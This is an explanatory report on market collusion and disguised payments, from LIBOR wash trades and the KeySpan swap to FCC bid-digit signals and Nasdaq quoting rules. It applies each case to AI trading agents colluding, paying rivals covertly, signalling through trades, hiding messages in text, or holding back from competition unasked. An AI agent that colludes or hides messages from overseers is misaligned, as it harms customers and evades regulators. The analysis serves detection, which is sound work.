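In the LIBOR affair, traders paid people who were on neither side of the trade. LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate, calculated each day from estimates that a panel of banks submitted, and it determined payments on an enormous volume of loans and swaps. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK regulator, found in its *Final Notice* (2012) to the Swiss bank UBS that traders there had tried to move the rate to benefit their own positions. One of them, whom the FSA calls Trader A, enlisted brokers, who arrange deals between banks for a commission. The brokers were in touch with the other panel banks and could press them to submit the rates he wanted.

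On 18 September 2008, a UBS trader told a broker at Martin Brokers in London that if the six-month yen rate stayed unchanged, he would pay "50,000 dollars, 100,000 dollars... whatever you want". The next day the broker booked two wash trades. In each, UBS entered a deal with another bank and reversed it with the same bank on the same day, for the same amount. The deals cancelled out, so neither bank gained anything from the other, but UBS still owed the broker commission, which served as the promised payment.

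Counting those two, the broker had booked nine such trades by late August 2009. The FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), put the resulting fees at £258,151 in its *Final Notice* (2014) to Martin Brokers. The FSA had earlier given a figure of more than £170,000, perhaps because it counted only what UBS paid. Commission on each wash trade ranged from about £6,000 to almost £30,000, compared with the yen desk's average of £490.

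The scheme needed other banks to take the opposite side, and the brokers sometimes promised those banks' traders entertainment in return. In September 2008 one broker asked a trader at the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) to take a trade from another bank and give it straight back, and offered him lunch for the whole desk. Six months later the broker promised the same trader he would be "looked after in Vegas". In its *Final Notice* (2013) to RBS, the FSA counted at least 30 wash trades by that trader. RBS paid two broking firms at least £211,000 in commissions on 25 of them, and the bank on the opposite side paid the commissions on the other five.

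The trader worried most about the paperwork. In December 2008 he realised that an electronic system for recording swaps would show two identical trades going in and out, and told the broker, "This will be a fucking disaster now." No disaster followed, because RBS never noticed any of the trades.

Much of the money never reached the people it was meant to reward. Martin Brokers kept 70% of the desk's net profit and shared the rest equally among eight to ten brokers, so even before costs, £258,151 would have brought each of them less than £10,000. The traders were also paying with their employers' money. Payments between AI agents would similarly move money from one firm's account to another's. A payment would influence the receiving agent only if the agent had some reason to care about its firm's profit.

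Fees could also serve as cover for payments. For at least 18 months, UBS paid a different broking firm £15,000 a quarter for what they called a "fixing service", on top of the fees in its existing contract. One broker there received £5,000 of each payment.

By the broad definition, a money pass is also a kind of wash trade, because it leaves both parties without a position. Unlike other wash trades, its two halves have different prices, which moves money from one party to the other. The two halves of the LIBOR trades had the same price, so adding up each bank's gains and losses against the other would have revealed nothing, and an investigator had to look at the fees. Under US futures law, the CFTC treats any sale as fictitious if it appears to go through the open market but avoids the market's risk or price competition. This covers wash sales, prearranged trades and money passes.

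### Moving money without paying anyone

Deutsche Bank's mirror trades moved far more money than any of these schemes, but they may not have paid anyone. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2017) to the bank describes them. A Russian customer bought shares from the bank's Moscow subsidiary for roubles, and at the same moment a customer from outside Russia sold the same number of the same shares to Deutsche Bank in London for dollars.

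Suppose the shares cost 350 roubles each in Moscow, or $10. One company buys 250,000 of them for 87.5 million roubles, and another sells 250,000 for $2.5 million. Together, the companies own the same number of shares as before and have made no profit or loss, but they have 87.5 million fewer roubles in Russia and $2.5 million more abroad.

Customers used more than 2,400 such trades between April 2012 and October 2014 to move over $6 billion out of Russia, to accounts in countries including Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia. The bank later found another $3.8 billion of suspicious trades, and the FCA believes most of them were one side of other mirror trades. The FCA called the pattern "highly suggestive of financial crime" and fined the bank £163 million for its weak controls against money laundering.

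The mirror trades could use some of Russia's most liquid shares because each customer dealt directly with Deutsche Bank, so no stranger could take the other side. Marcus needed contracts that nobody else wanted because he had to find his own counterparty in an open order book. He also had to trade at a price that favoured Tech Power, whereas the mirror-trading customers needed no price difference because they wanted to move the full value of the shares.

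The companies on the two sides shared directors, owners, employees or addresses. If the same people really owned both, they had only changed the currency and location of their own money. If the owners were different, the trades carried a payment, because one owner had given up roubles and the other had received dollars. The order records would look the same in both cases, so an investigator has to find out who owns the companies. An investigator would also have to find out who is behind two AI agents that trade at odd prices, since they may work for rivals or for two subsidiaries of one firm that is moving money between its own accounts.

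### Honest trades at bad prices

People also lose money to each other every day without arranging it. A pension fund that must raise cash by noon may sell thinly traded shares for $24.50 when a patient seller could get $25. The buyer gains 50 cents a share at the fund's expense, and neither has done anything wrong. The record of that sale could look identical to that of one of Miller's one-way trades, but the fund would have sold to anyone at that price and would have taken a better one, while Miller had already decided which account would benefit.

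A long series of losses to one counterparty looks worse, but it can also be innocent. Suppose an agent underestimates the chance of wet weather and keeps offering contracts at 40 cents when 50 would be fair. Every agent that notices will buy from it. If only one rival trades weather contracts, the records will show money flowing steadily from one firm to the other, just as they would if the first firm were paying off a debt. The losses here come from bad forecasts, which the agent's developers would probably want to know about.

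Evidence about the losing agent's alternatives would help distinguish deliberate payments from poor forecasting. Poor forecasting alone does not explain why an agent would turn down 50 cents from a stranger and then sell to its rival for 40. Evidence from other markets would also help, particularly if the losses tend to come soon after auctions in which the rival did not bid.

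## Derivatives and bets that change what a party wants

An investigator can add up the losses from a money pass, but a contract that gives a firm a reason not to compete may be fairly priced. The main documented example is a pair of swaps on New York electricity capacity, and the companies involved settled before any trial. The rest of the evidence comes from economic models and people's bets, and none of it involves AI agents.

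### The New York capacity auction

Companies that sell electricity to consumers in New York must also buy capacity, which is generating power that plants keep available for periods of peak demand. Because transmission lines can bring only so much power into New York City, retailers there had to buy 80% of their capacity from generators in the city. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2010) describes the auctions for this capacity. The grid operator ranked suppliers' bids from lowest to highest and accepted them until it had enough. The last bid accepted set the price for everyone, and any capacity bid at a higher price went unsold.

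Three companies, KeySpan, Astoria and NRG, owned much of the city's capacity, and the auctions could not meet demand without capacity from all three. Regulators therefore capped their bids. KeySpan, the largest with about 2,400 megawatts (MW), had the highest cap. From June 2003 to December 2005 the city needed almost all the capacity available, so KeySpan could bid its cap, set the price for the whole market and still sell nearly all its capacity.

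KeySpan expected this to end in 2006, when new plants would add about 1,000 MW. If it kept bidding its cap, it would be the highest bidder, and the surplus capacity left unsold would be its own. That could cost it as much as $90 million a year. It could bid lower and sell more, but its rivals might undercut it. It also considered buying Astoria's plants, which were for sale, but concluded that acquiring its largest competitor would raise market power concerns.

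### Two swaps with one bank

According to the department, KeySpan then acquired a financial interest in Astoria's capacity without buying the plants. On 18 January 2006 it signed a swap with the bank Morgan Stanley covering 1,800 MW, roughly as much as Astoria owned. In any month when the market price exceeded $7.57 per kilowatt, the bank would pay KeySpan the difference on all 1,800 MW. If the price was lower, KeySpan would pay the bank.

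A week earlier, the bank had signed an offsetting contract with Astoria for the same amount at $7.07. Astoria would pay the bank when the price was above that level and be paid when it was below. At a market price of $12, Astoria would owe the bank $8.9 million for the month and the bank would owe KeySpan $8.0 million. The bank kept the difference of 50 cents a kilowatt, or $900,000 a month, whatever the price. It earned about $21.6 million in all, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2011) in its case against Morgan Stanley. That total equals 24 months of payments, although the contracts were originally meant to run for three years from May 2006.

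KeySpan and Astoria made no contract with each other. The department's reply to public comments, published in the Federal Register as *United States v. Keyspan Corporation; Public Comments and Response* (2010), states that KeySpan knew of Astoria's role but that the bank did not tell Astoria about KeySpan. Astoria apparently believed that the bank had found a counterparty that was not a competitor. The department challenged the agreement between KeySpan and the bank.

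After the swap took effect in May 2006, KeySpan consistently bid its cap and left a significant part of its capacity unsold. The market price did not fall, despite the new plants. This went on until March 2008, when New York State required KeySpan to bid its capacity at zero as a condition of approving its sale to another company.

### Why holding out paid better

An example with invented prices shows how the swap could change KeySpan's best strategy. Suppose KeySpan can sell 1,400 MW at its cap of $12 per kilowatt, or all 2,400 MW if it competes and the price falls to $8. Ignoring costs, its monthly revenue would be:

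| Strategy | Revenue from sales | Received from the swap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid the cap: 1,400 MW at $12 | $16.8 million | $8.0 million | $24.8 million |
| Compete: 2,400 MW at $8 | $19.2 million | $0.8 million | $20.0 million |

Without the swap, KeySpan makes $2.4 million more by competing than by holding out. The swap makes a $4 price cut cost KeySpan another $7.2 million, so it makes $4.8 million more by holding out.

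The size of the contract affects this comparison, but the fixed price of $7.57 does not, because KeySpan pays it whichever strategy it chooses. Without the swap, competing is worthwhile as long as the price stays above $7, but with the swap the price has to stay above about $9.14. An investigator who checked only whether $7.57 was a fair price would therefore miss the swap's effect on KeySpan's bidding.

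If KeySpan had bought Astoria's plants, a $4 price cut would have cost it the same $7.2 million in revenue on those 1,800 MW, which is why the department compared the swap to an acquisition. The swap gave KeySpan no control over Astoria's bids, but KeySpan didn't need it because it could keep the price up by itself while Astoria went on selling everything it had.

### The case for the swap as a hedge

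Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US electricity markets, had investigated the same swaps and found no manipulation or collusion. FERC's *Findings of a Non-Public Investigation of Potential Market Manipulation by Suppliers* (2008) notes that KeySpan had generally bid its cap since the winter of 2003–04, long before the swap, and had made this part of its risk procedures in 2004. KeySpan had also published the swap's terms soon after signing it.

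KeySpan's own forecasts gave it a reason to keep bidding its cap, which it expected would earn it $173 million a year. If it bid less, it might earn up to $233 million, but if every large supplier bid low it might earn only $70 million. Bidding low therefore meant risking $103 million to gain at most $60 million, which would have been the better gamble only if KeySpan thought the $233 million outcome at least 63% likely. Outside economists told KeySpan in November 2005 that bidding the cap would be its best strategy even without the swap. However, their study left out the $233 million scenario, the only one of the three in which bidding low paid better.

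The department replied that KeySpan could have offered parts of its capacity at different prices, rather than bidding all of it high or all of it low, and that this would have limited its losses if rivals undercut it. The department thought that without the swap, all three large suppliers would have done this and prices would have settled below the caps but above the fully competitive level. It could not say how far prices would have fallen.

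Astoria's contract was clearly a hedge. The investors buying its plants wanted predictable income to support their borrowing, and the contract gave them about $7.07 per kilowatt on 1,800 MW whatever the market price. KeySpan's swap is harder to call a hedge. A company that sells capacity already gains when the price rises and loses when it falls, and the swap increased both the gains and the losses. In April 2008, the last month of the swap, KeySpan had to pay about $12.2 million.

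FERC's staff argued that the swap protected KeySpan against losing sales to the new plants. The swap brought in almost $35 million a year, against an expected shortfall of about $80 million. But it made money only while the price stayed high, and KeySpan could keep the price high by leaving capacity unsold. KeySpan may have been betting on a strategy it had already chosen, while many others expected prices to fall. Even so, the swap gave KeySpan less reason to change its strategy later. The staff acknowledged this extra incentive but found no evidence that it had changed KeySpan's bids.

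No court decided which account was right. KeySpan gave up $12 million of the roughly $49 million it had earned from the swap, and Morgan Stanley gave up $4.8 million. Con Edison, a large buyer of capacity, estimated that KeySpan's bidding had cost consumers about $157 million in the 2006 capability year alone. In *Memorandum & Order*, Judge Pauley (2012) approved Morgan Stanley's settlement but called it "a relatively mild sanction". He noted that the government had not proved its case and that the bank might have had good defences.

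Lawyers Evans and Zachary (2010), in *Swap Gets Wholesale Generator Into Trouble*, thought that even after the case, most swaps generators use to hedge would raise no antitrust problem, but they advised generators to be careful when a competitor in the same market is involved.

### Selling ahead and buying ahead

Astoria's contract was economically much like selling 1,800 MW in advance at a fixed price, and KeySpan's was like buying the same amount. Economists call such deals forward contracts, or futures if they trade on exchanges. The later market, where the goods change hands, is called the spot market.

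A firm that has sold some of its output in advance usually competes harder in the spot market. *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency* (Allaz and Vila, 1993) models two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose each unit costs $10 to make and sells for $100 minus $1 for every unit the two firms produce. With no forward contracts, each firm produces 30 units, the price is $40, and each earns $900. If a firm has already sold 18 units at a fixed price, a lower spot price doesn't reduce its income from those units, so it has less reason to hold back production.

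Each firm wants to sell ahead because doing so also makes its rival produce less. If only one firm does it, it can raise its profit to about $1,013. But if both do, each sells 18 units in advance and produces 36 in total, which lowers the price to $28 and each firm's profit to $648. This is a prisoner's dilemma whose outcome benefits customers. If the firms have several chances to sell ahead, the price falls further, to about $14 after ten rounds.

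The model assumes identical firms, linear demand, constant unit costs, and traders who predict the spot price correctly, so nobody makes money on the contracts themselves. It also assumes that the firms can see each other's contracts and compete only once in the spot market. Breitmoser (2012), in *Allaz-Vila competition with non-linear costs or demands*, found that under other kinds of demand or cost, forward trading still makes the market more competitive but never fully competitive.

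Whether rivals can see the contracts matters more. In *Strategic forward contracting and observability*, Hughes and Kao showed that firms with no risk to hedge prefer not to sell ahead at all if they cannot see each other's positions. A secret contract cannot make a rival cut production, but it still affects the firm that holds it. In *Secret Bilateral Forward Contracting*, Van Moer found that a secret contract between two producers changes how much those two produce, but not how much outsiders do. KeySpan's swap could therefore have kept prices up even if nobody else had known about it.

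A producer can also buy its own product forward, so that it gains on the contract when the spot price rises. *Softening Competition through Forward Trading* (Mahenc and Salanié, 2002) models two firms that sell similar but not identical goods and choose prices rather than quantities. When one firm raises its price, the other profits by raising its own a little. Each firm can therefore gain by buying some of its own output forward, because this commits it to a higher price and leads its rival to raise its price too.

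For example, suppose that production costs nothing and that each firm sells 110 units, minus two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's. Without forward contracts, both charge $36.67 and earn about $2,689. With them, each buys 10 units of its own product forward, charges $40, sells 70 units and earns $2,800. The extra money comes from customers, since neither firm profits from its forward contracts or pays the other.

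This model also assumes that the firms' positions are public, that traders predict prices correctly, and that a trader who has promised to deliver can pay a penalty instead, which prevents the producers from raising the price without limit. Mahenc and Salanié point to real cases in which producers held such positions and prices were high. On 15 November 1978, traders from coffee-producing countries held 35% of the contracts to buy coffee on the New York exchange. Shortly afterward, the Bogota Group, an alliance of producing countries, was accused of fixing prices.

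More complicated contracts can have similar effects. *Relaxing competition through speculation* (Holmberg and Willems, 2015) describes producers that sell forward contracts and buy options on the same product. The combination commits each producer to supply less as the price rises. Its competitors then lose fewer sales when they raise prices, so they charge more. An investigator would have to assess the whole portfolio, because the forward sales alone would look like a reason to compete.

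### When the firms keep meeting

These models describe firms that compete once, while many trading agents would meet the same rivals repeatedly. *Forward trading and collusion in oligopoly* (Liski and Montero, 2005) models two identical firms that trade forward contracts and then compete in the spot market, repeatedly and with no final round. If either firm cheats, both compete fully from then on. Under these conditions, selling forward can help the firms collude, even though it makes them more competitive in a single round.

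Suppose the firms set prices and can together earn $100 per period. With no forward contracts, a firm that slightly undercuts its partner can take nearly all $100 once, but then loses its $50 share in every later period. Colluding is worthwhile only if the firm values a dollar of next period's profit at 50 cents or more today. Economists call this value the discount factor.

If the firms have already sold half their output ahead, a cheat can compete for only what is left. Its best price cut now earns it $56.25, while it would have made $25 that period by staying loyal. The firms can sustain collusion as long as a dollar next period is worth at least 38 cents now. More generally, if they have sold a fraction *x* of their output one period ahead, the discount factor must be at least

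1 − 2 / ((2 − *x*)² + 2*x*)

This falls from one half when they sell nothing ahead to one third when they sell everything ahead. Cheating in the forward market doesn't work in this model, because traders see the extra sales immediately and will no longer pay the high price.

If the firms choose quantities instead, existing forward sales make collusion harder to sustain, so colluding firms may prefer to buy ahead. Liski and Montero also note that a regulator can make collusion harder by requiring firms to sell a large share of their output in advance.

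Secret forward trading can undermine collusion too. *Forward Trading and Collusion in Supply Functions* (Wölfing, 2019) studies firms that bid a schedule of prices and quantities, as in many electricity markets. A firm planning to cheat can first sell forward at the high price that traders expect, then flood the market. If traders cannot see who is selling, they will suspect such a plan and refuse to pay the high price. Wölfing concludes that collusion cannot survive alongside a forward market that is anonymous and active. He cites a study of electricity in the US Midwest, where unusually high profit margins disappeared after a policy change increased trading in the forward market.

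Regulators have good reason to encourage generators to sell ahead, particularly in anonymous markets, so it would be a mistake to restrict producers' forward trading simply because one swap allegedly raised prices. A large producer that buys ahead, or otherwise profits from high prices in a market where it also sells, is a better target for scrutiny.

### Bets that reward an act

A bet can reward a specific act in the same way. In December 1962 three footballers at Sheffield Wednesday, Peter Swan, David Layne and Tony Kay, bet on their own team to lose at Ipswich, and it lost 2–0. All three went to prison in 1965. Bookmakers who didn't know about the plan paid their winnings, so whoever wanted the team to lose did not have to pay the players.

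A betting slip also removes much of the need for trust. If a fixer buys a slip for a player, the player doesn't have to rely on the fixer to pay after the match, because the bookmaker will. The fixer doesn't have to rely on the player's promise either, since the slip is worthless if the team wins. But the slip doesn't prove that the player did anything to cause a loss. Swan later maintained that the team had lost fairly, though he didn't know what he would have done if it had been winning. It was equally hard to establish what KeySpan would have bid without its swap.

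Credit default swaps can create similar incentives. The buyer pays a regular fee in return for compensation if a named company fails to pay its debts. In 2018 GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, held such swaps on Hovnanian, an American housebuilder. GSO offered Hovnanian cheap financing if it missed an interest payment it could easily afford.

Hovnanian owed the interest, about $1 million, to one of its own subsidiaries, so missing the payment would do it little harm. But the default could have triggered much larger payments from the swap sellers to GSO. One seller, the hedge fund Solus, sued. The CFTC warned in April that manufacturing a default might amount to market manipulation. Hovnanian missed the payment on 1 May, but GSO and Solus settled at the end of the month, and Hovnanian paid the interest before its grace period ran out. In 2019 the derivatives industry changed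 its standard terms so that a missed payment unrelated to a company's financial health would no longer trigger a swap payout.

KeySpan held its own swap, so the swap could influence its bids directly. Hovnanian did not stand to gain from GSO's swaps, so GSO had to share some of the expected winnings by offering it a cheap loan. Unlike in the disguised transfers described earlier, the money would have come from people who had agreed to insure against a genuine default.

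### When a contract can replace trust

Event contracts could in principle do for rival agents what the betting slip does for a fixer and a player. Suppose an agent expects to make $4,000 by bidding in an auction, and its rival wants it to stay out. An exchange offers contracts that pay $1 if the auction price ends up below $85,000. The chance of that is 10% if the agent bids and 80% if it doesn't. Each contract it holds is then worth 70 cents more if it stays out, so with more than 5,714 contracts it does better by not bidding. In general, it will stay out if

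*n* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) > *G*

where *n* is the number of $1 contracts it holds, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the chances of a payout if it stays out and if it bids, and *G* is the profit it gives up.

The price of the contracts affects whether the agent buys them, but not what it does once it holds them. At 10 cents each, 6,000 contracts cost $600 and pay $4,800 on average if the agent stays out. That leaves $4,200, slightly more than the $4,000 it would make by bidding. At 80 cents each, the contracts cost $4,800, so the agent would make nothing on them and give up the $4,000. It can therefore finance its own reward only while other traders don't realise that it plans to stay out. If they do realise, the rival has to pay for the contracts or sell them below the market price, which leaves the traces of a disguised transfer.

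The exchange normally guarantees the payout, so the agent doesn't need to rely on its rival to pay. But the rival needs some assurance that the agent will keep the contracts until the auction. On an active exchange, the agent could show its rival the contracts, sell them a second later and bid as usual. It could also keep them and make an opposite bet elsewhere. A private contract that takes time to cancel is a stronger commitment, though its holder may still be able to offset it with another dealer.

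The contract must also depend on something the agent largely controls. If many other bidders are likely to turn up, staying out may raise the chance of a low price by only 5 percentage points. The agent would then need more than 80,000 contracts instead of 5,714, and a purchase that large would probably move the price and attract attention. No exchange is likely to list a contract on whether one agent bids less aggressively than it could have, so colluders would still have to rely on repeated dealings and the threat of retaliation for that kind of conduct.

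Finally, the contract can affect the bids only if whoever decides on them takes it into account. KeySpan's trader testified that he considered only the capacity market, not the swap, when he reviewed whether to bid below the cap. If that is true, the swap could have influenced the bids only through his superiors. Similarly, if a firm tells its purchasing agent only to minimise the cost of supplies, the agent has no reason to respond to a derivative held by another department. An agent that can see the firm's whole portfolio and tries to maximise its total profit does have a reason, and it might hold back from competing even if the firm bought the contract as an honest hedge and nobody asked the agent to collude.

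## Trades and bids as messages

Colluders have to agree on who will do what before they can pay each other or give up a sale. In the metal auction, the two agents had to agree which of them would yield, and one could have proposed an arrangement by buying an unusual number of weather contracts. The evidence on such messages comes from a theorem about idealised players and from two American markets run by people.

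### What makes a channel covert

Buying contracts to send a coded message would use a covert channel, because an exchange accepts orders for trading and only someone who knew the code would see the message. An oil company that announces on Friday that it will raise petrol prices on Monday also sends a signal, and its rivals may respond by raising their own prices. That channel is not covert, because drivers and regulators can read the same announcement.

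Honest trades reveal information too. When a fund known for good research buys heavily, other traders infer that the price will rise. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which auctions licences to use radio frequencies, published every bid in its early auctions partly so that bidders could learn from one another what an unproven technology might be worth. If a firm would have made the same bid with nobody watching, it has sent no covert message, even if its rivals learn a lot from the bid. A covert message consists of the changes a firm makes to its bid in order to tell an observer something.

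### How much information actions can carry

In *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, Cuff and Zhao (2011) asked, as an illustration, how much two trading systems could communicate through the timing of their trades without hurting their profits. They proved a theorem about the general problem but did not answer the question for any actual market.

In their set-up, one player sees a series of random events, such as changes in market conditions, and takes an action for each. A second player sees only those actions and then chooses its own. If *X* stands for the events, *A* for the first player's actions and *B* for the second player's, the two can achieve a given pattern of behaviour only if

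*H*(*A*) ≥ *I*(*X*; *A*, *B*)

Here *H*(*A*) is the variety in the first player's actions, measured in bits, and the right-hand side is how much both players' actions together reveal about the events. An equivalent version is easier to apply to trading. The variety in the first player's actions that the events do not explain must be at least as great as the information about the events that the second player's actions add to the first player's.

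An action chosen to inform a partner is usually not the most profitable one. Suppose an agent has to buy within the next eight seconds. If every second is equally good, its choice of second can carry three bits, enough to pick out one of eight prearranged messages, without reducing its profit. But if one second is more profitable than the rest and the agent always chooses it, its timing reveals no more than an honest trade's would. To communicate more, it must sometimes trade at a less profitable moment.

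A guessing game that Gossner, Hernández and Neyman solved in 2003 shows how large this sacrifice should be. Alice knows a long random sequence of zeros and ones, and Bob does not. In each round both guess the next digit, and they score a point only if both are right. They can agree on a strategy beforehand, but once the game starts they can communicate only through their guesses.

If Alice always guesses correctly, Bob learns nothing about the digits to come, and they average 0.5 points a round. They do better if Alice uses every odd-numbered round to tell Bob the next digit. They then score in only a quarter of the odd rounds but in all the even ones, for an average of 0.625. Cuff and Zhao give the best possible average as 0.82, although their formula gives 0.81. To reach it, Alice and Bob each guess wrong in about one round in eight. About half of Alice's mistakes don't lower the score,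 because Bob is also wrong in those rounds.

Cuff and Zhao also proved that the best average stays the same if Bob sees only Alice's guesses and not the correct digits. A partner would therefore not need to know much about the market to follow the messages. However, Bob sees all of Alice's guesses and knows they are hers, whereas an agent on an anonymous exchange would have to pick out its partner's orders from everyone else's. The theorem also doesn't consider an observer who is trying to detect the messages.

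### Market numbers in spectrum bids

Between August 1996 and January 1997, the FCC auctioned 1,479 licences for mobile phone services, three in each of 493 numbered markets. Bidding on all of them stayed open until a round passed with no new bids. After each round, the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name. Bidders could enter any whole number of dollars above a minimum, so they could use the last three digits to identify a market, adding at most $999 to the bid.

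The Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp* (1998) describes how Omnipoint and NextWave had been outbidding each other for a licence in Toledo, Ohio, which was market 444. In round 170, Omnipoint also bid $513,444 for Lancaster and $67,444 for Salisbury, two markets that NextWave wanted, and withdrew both bids in the same round. In the next round, it bid $512,444 and $66,444 for them, and NextWave outbid it. NextWave then stopped bidding for Toledo, although the department believed NextWave would have paid more, and Omnipoint stopped bidding for the other two markets.

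The department brought similar cases against Mercury, which was competing with High Plains for Lubbock, Texas, and against 21st Century Bidding. All three companies settled without admitting anything and agreed not to put licence numbers in future bids. High Plains had complained to the FCC about Mercury's bids. According to RCR Wireless, Mercury replied that "trailing numbers" and retaliatory bids were common in these auctions and that no rule prohibited them.

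The department noted several innocent reasons to bid in a rival's market: a bidder might have changed its strategy, spotted a cheap licence, or needed to bid somewhere to keep its right to bid later. Odd digits can be innocent too. NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011 as a kind of signature, and 1,551 bids ended in 1, probably to top a rival's bid in the same round by a dollar. These explanations do not fit Omnipoint's bids well, since it withdrew them at once and repeated the same three digits at a lower price.

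Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, searched all 23,157 bids for such conduct. They found 37 episodes of retaliation, 23 of which used coded digits. Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On two of the three types of licence, these six paid $2.50 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34.

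It is less clear whether the signals caused this difference. Bidders did not pay appreciably less for the particular licences they won by signalling. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that bidders signalled mainly where competition was fiercest, and that the threat of retaliation may have kept prices down elsewhere. They also warn that some apparent signals may be coincidences.

The FCC later made bidders choose from a short menu of amounts, which ended the use of digits as codes. With nine options, a bid can carry only about 3 bits, and naming one of 493 markets takes about 9. Higher options were also expensive, because each step up the menu added roughly a tenth to the bid. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, found that about 99% of bids in the auctions of 2000 and 2006 were for the lowest amount on the menu. In a large auction of 1995–96,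 where bidders could set their own amounts, only 51% were for the minimum.

Bidders could also retaliate without encoding messages in the digits of their bids. In 2006 Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for Hawaii, and T-Mobile immediately bid for Cavalier's licence in Columbia, Missouri, where it had never bid before. Cavalier never bid for Hawaii again. In the 2008 auction, the FCC hid bidders' names until the end. By Bajari and Yeo's strictest test, episodes that looked like retaliation fell from 38 in the 2006 auction to 17 in 2008, even though the 2008 auction had more than twice as many bids. Bajari and Yeo do not treat this as proof that hiding names reduced retaliation, because the two auctions also differed in other ways. Bidders in 2008 could not see whom they were outbidding, so many of the 17 episodes were probably coincidences, which suggests that some of the 38 were too.

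### The missing eighths on Nasdaq

In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market usually quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) reports almost no odd eighths in the quotes for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple. If dealers use only even eighths, the gap between the best bid and the best offer cannot be less than 25 cents. Someone who buys and then resells 1,000 shares therefore loses at least $250 to the gap, when the loss might have been $125.

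SEC investigators listened to thousands of hours of taped phone calls and reported in 1996 that dealers had followed a common rule. A dealer whose bid and offer were at least 75 cents apart was supposed to quote only even eighths. Other dealers could therefore tell from the width of a dealer's quote which price steps to use. Each quote carried the dealer's name, so the others could also see who had broken the rule. Some dealers harassed offenders by phone or refused to trade with them.

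This was closer to a public signal than a secret code, since anyone could see the quotes. The dealers' own association had evidence of the rule by 1990. The Department of Justice found no sign that all the dealers had ever expressly agreed to it. Traders described it as a tradition or an "ethic", and senior traders taught it to junior ones. The department still sued 24 firms in *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al.*, alleging that they had inflated the gap by following and enforcing the rule.

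Several economists offered innocent explanations. Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, points out that dealers had to honour their quotes for at least 1,000 shares, so they quoted wider spreads to protect themselves from better-informed traders. He also notes that people tend to choose even numbers for large amounts. Any of more than 500 dealers could start trading a stock at two days' notice, which should have undermined a cartel. Godek's *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (1996) attributes the pattern to brokers sending orders to favoured dealers regardless of their quotes, which would leave little reward for a better quote.

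Benston also re-examined stocks that had moved from Nasdaq to other exchanges. An earlier study had found that the gap narrowed more for stocks that dealers had quoted in even eighths, and cited this as evidence of collusion. Benston traced the difference to 21 thinly traded stocks with gaps of $1.50 or more. This weakens the case that the rule cost investors a lot, but it does not explain why dealers phoned each other to complain about odd eighths.

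The same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks on Instinet, a private trading system that did not show their names. This is also hard to reconcile with the innocent explanations. The SEC thought dealers behaved differently there partly because they were anonymous, but more because prices on Instinet did not change what they had to offer the public.

The pattern also changed suddenly. Newspapers reported Christie and Schultz's findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using many more odd eighths, and the bid-ask gaps in those stocks fell by nearly half (Christie, Harris and Schultz 1994, *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes*). Apple followed the next trading day. Dealers' costs and risks can hardly have fallen by half overnight. However, Benston notes that later studies did not find the same reaction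 in most of the other stocks.

In January 1997, the SEC began phasing in rules that required dealers to display customers' orders that beat their own quotes. The public best price also began to include orders that dealers placed on anonymous systems such as Instinet. The minimum price step for most Nasdaq stocks fell to a sixteenth of a dollar that year. The gaps between bids and offers narrowed, but dealers did not entirely give up their habit of avoiding odd price steps. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003), in *Market Maker Quotation Behavior and Pretrade Transparency*, studied 87 stocks over two weeks in September 1997. When a named dealer alone was offering the best price, that price was an odd number of sixteenths only 11.7% of the time, compared with 49.1% on the anonymous systems that dealers preferred.

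Smaller price increments alone had therefore not stopped dealers who quoted under their own names from avoiding every other price. Anonymity probably did more, because it kept dealers from identifying and punishing rivals. Dealers in a hurry to sell may also have preferred the anonymous systems, which may explain some of the difference.

### Keeping the bargain

Both of these cases were discovered partly because the signals were easy to read. Omnipoint had no private code with NextWave, so it had to choose one that a rival could work out unaided, which meant an investigator could too. Two agents that agreed on a code in advance could use one much harder to spot. AI agents may not need to use trades as messages, since some can write to each other openly, and researchers have shown in tests that language models can hide messages in ordinary text.

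Better codes would not make colluders keep their word. In Cramton and Schwartz's data, retaliation succeeded in 12 of 23 attempts with coded digits and in 7 of 14 without them, so the codes seem to have added little. NextWave had a reason to give up Toledo because Omnipoint could make Lancaster and Salisbury more expensive for it, and would leave it alone there in return. On Nasdaq, dealers who broke the rule risked losing other dealers' business. B's agent in the metal auction would have no such reason to stay out if it received only a message, because A's agent could promise it $8,000 in perfect secrecy, win the metal at $80,000 and never pay.

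## Trading algorithms that collude without messages or payments

Some agents may be able to collude without any channel at all, as neighbouring petrol stations can. Economists have found this kind of collusion in simulated shops run by algorithms that learn by trial and error. In simulated financial markets, such algorithms often earn more than competing traders would, but it is less clear that they punish cheating. All of this evidence comes from simulations, apart from one study of petrol stations.

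### How the algorithms learn to set prices

Most of these experiments use Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with an entry for each action in each situation, and each entry estimates how much that action will earn, now and later. After every action, the agent updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit just earned + *ρ* × best estimate for the next situation)

*α* is the weight on new experience, and *ρ* is what a dollar next period is worth today. If the old estimate is 100, the agent earns 20, and the highest estimate for the next situation is 90, then with *α* = 0.15 and *ρ* = 0.95 the new estimate is 100.8. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, and these random trials die out over time. Since the update includes later profits, the estimate for a price cut falls if rivals tend to retaliate, even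 if the agent has no concept of rivals.

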